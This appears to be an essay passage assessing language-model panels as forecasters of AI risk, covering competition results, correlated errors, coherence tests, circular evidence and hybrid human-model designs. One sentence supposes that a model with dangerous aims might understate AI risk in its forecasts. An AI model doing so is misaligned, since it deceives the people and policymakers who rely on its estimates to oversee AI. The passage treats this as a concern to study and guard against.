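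Competitions with current human forecasters have had similar results. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer's Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (p = 0.94). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20. The top four individuals were still human, and a team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of the ten best, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

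Many of the winning systems are specialised, with their own ways of searching for evidence and combining several models, so their record is weak evidence of how well five personas answering from a briefing would perform. The questions they answer also resolve quickly, unlike a question about 2050.

Much less is known about how well models make conditional forecasts. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that models were significantly worse at these when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff, who were working on a better test, thought that models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. AIRO's factor of 1.42 depends on models' skill at conditional forecasting, which nobody has yet measured well.

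Models also have difficulty forecasting AI progress, as people do. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI did solve one. Telling a model to assume fast AI progress doesn't seem to fix this. The institute's staff said the model just raises its estimates on every AI-related question, without working out what fast progress would imply.

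### Shared errors and circular evidence

People on a panel have read different things and worked in different places, whereas language models learn from much the same text. AIRO's four models also come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the errors of five forecasters have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging those of 1.2 independent forecasters. With a thousand forecasters, the equivalent number would rise to only 1.25. Human experts' errors are correlated too, but recruiting someone from another field can reduce that correlation, while giving the same model another persona apparently does little.

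Neither kind of panel has true answers to check its estimates against. Lorenz and Fritz reply that estimates can still fail tests that any reliable estimate would pass, and a simulated panel is much easier to test because it can answer thousands of questions without tiring. One such test is coherence. Suppose a model gives two mutually exclusive events chances of 30% and 20%, but gives a 60% chance that one or the other will happen. If bets paying $1 were priced at these chances, a gambler could bet on each event for a total of 50 cents, sell a bet that either will happen for 60 cents, and make 10 cents whatever happened.

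Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in language models' forecasts of stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. This is a concern for risk models, whose parameters are closely connected. A forecast that passes this test can still be badly wrong.

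A more specific objection is that AI models may be biased when they forecast the dangers of AI. Their developers control their training and have a commercial interest in the answer, and a model with dangerous aims might have a reason to understate the risk. Human experts can have a stake too, and LEAP includes people from industry. AIRO's models also gave higher risk estimates than LEAP's experts, which is some evidence against a general tendency to understate risk. But nobody knows what an unbiased answer would be, so a forecast of 6% could still be too low. Comparing models from more developers, including their answers about each other's products, would help reveal a commercial bias, but it would be less useful for detecting a bias that all the models shared.

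The evidence can also be circular because AIRO's models search the web, where they can read LEAP's published forecasts, and LEAP's experts can read AIRO's. If the two panels' forecasts converge, it may only be because each panel has read the other's. Lorenz and Fritz's comparisons with SaferAI's experts don't have this problem, because both SaferAI studies came out after the models' training data ended. AIRO could check for this circularity by asking the same models the same questions with the published forecasts hidden.

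Even an accurate simulated panel might not be a legitimate basis for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that "experts said 10%" is a poor explanation, and their complaint applies at least as strongly to a language model, which has no professional reputation to lose and can't answer for its advice. Companies could also choose whichever model gave the most convenient estimate, and Europe's code of practice might not rule this out because it doesn't specify a method.

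A simulated panel has the advantage over a closed workshop that it keeps a complete record, which outsiders can inspect and rerun. The record is less useful for explaining the panel's estimates. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 written reasons, from people and models, by the kinds of argument they contained. The panel and question an estimate came from explained 27.1% of the variation in estimated uplift, and adding the arguments raised this only to 28.9%. The Claude experts' $165,000 starting point didn't appear in their written reasons, and Lorenz and Fritz found it in separate records of the model's reasoning.

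### Saving the specialists for what matters

Lorenz and Fritz suggest keeping human specialists to estimate the core quantities in a risk model and using language models to fill in the less important ones, or using the models to update a human study as conditions change. This would make good use of specialists' scarce time, and a model could help without being as accurate as they are. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) examines when a model's forecast adds information to an existing one.

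The benefit of combining a model's forecast with an expert panel's depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose the model's typical error is twice as large as the panel's. If the errors are independent, giving the model a fifth of the weight reduces the variance of the error by 20% compared with using the panel alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the model is zero.

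Deciding which questions to leave to the specialists is harder. Sending them only the questions on which the simulated experts disagree would miss mistakes that the simulated experts share. Comparing GPT-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.1 would have flagged the number of criminal groups, but not the ransom question, which the specialists understood and both panels mostly misread in the same way. Sensitivity analysis could pick out the factors that affect the total most, but it will understate the importance of a factor if the simulated panel is too sure of it. Also sending the specialists a few questions chosen at random would give some protection.

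Nobody appears to have tested this design on a panel of safety specialists, and Lorenz and Fritz list combined human and model protocols as future work. SaferAI came closest by having one expert check all the uplift values from its simulated experts for implausible ones. Reviewing a draft is much quicker than estimating from scratch, but the draft can anchor the reviewer. Someone who sees an estimate of 27 criminal groups may never consider 175. A trial could show the model's draft to a random half of a panel before the panel answers questions whose true answers will soon be known. If the experts who saw the draft did better only where the model was right, and worse where it was wrong, the draft would save time but undermine the independent judgement they were recruited for.
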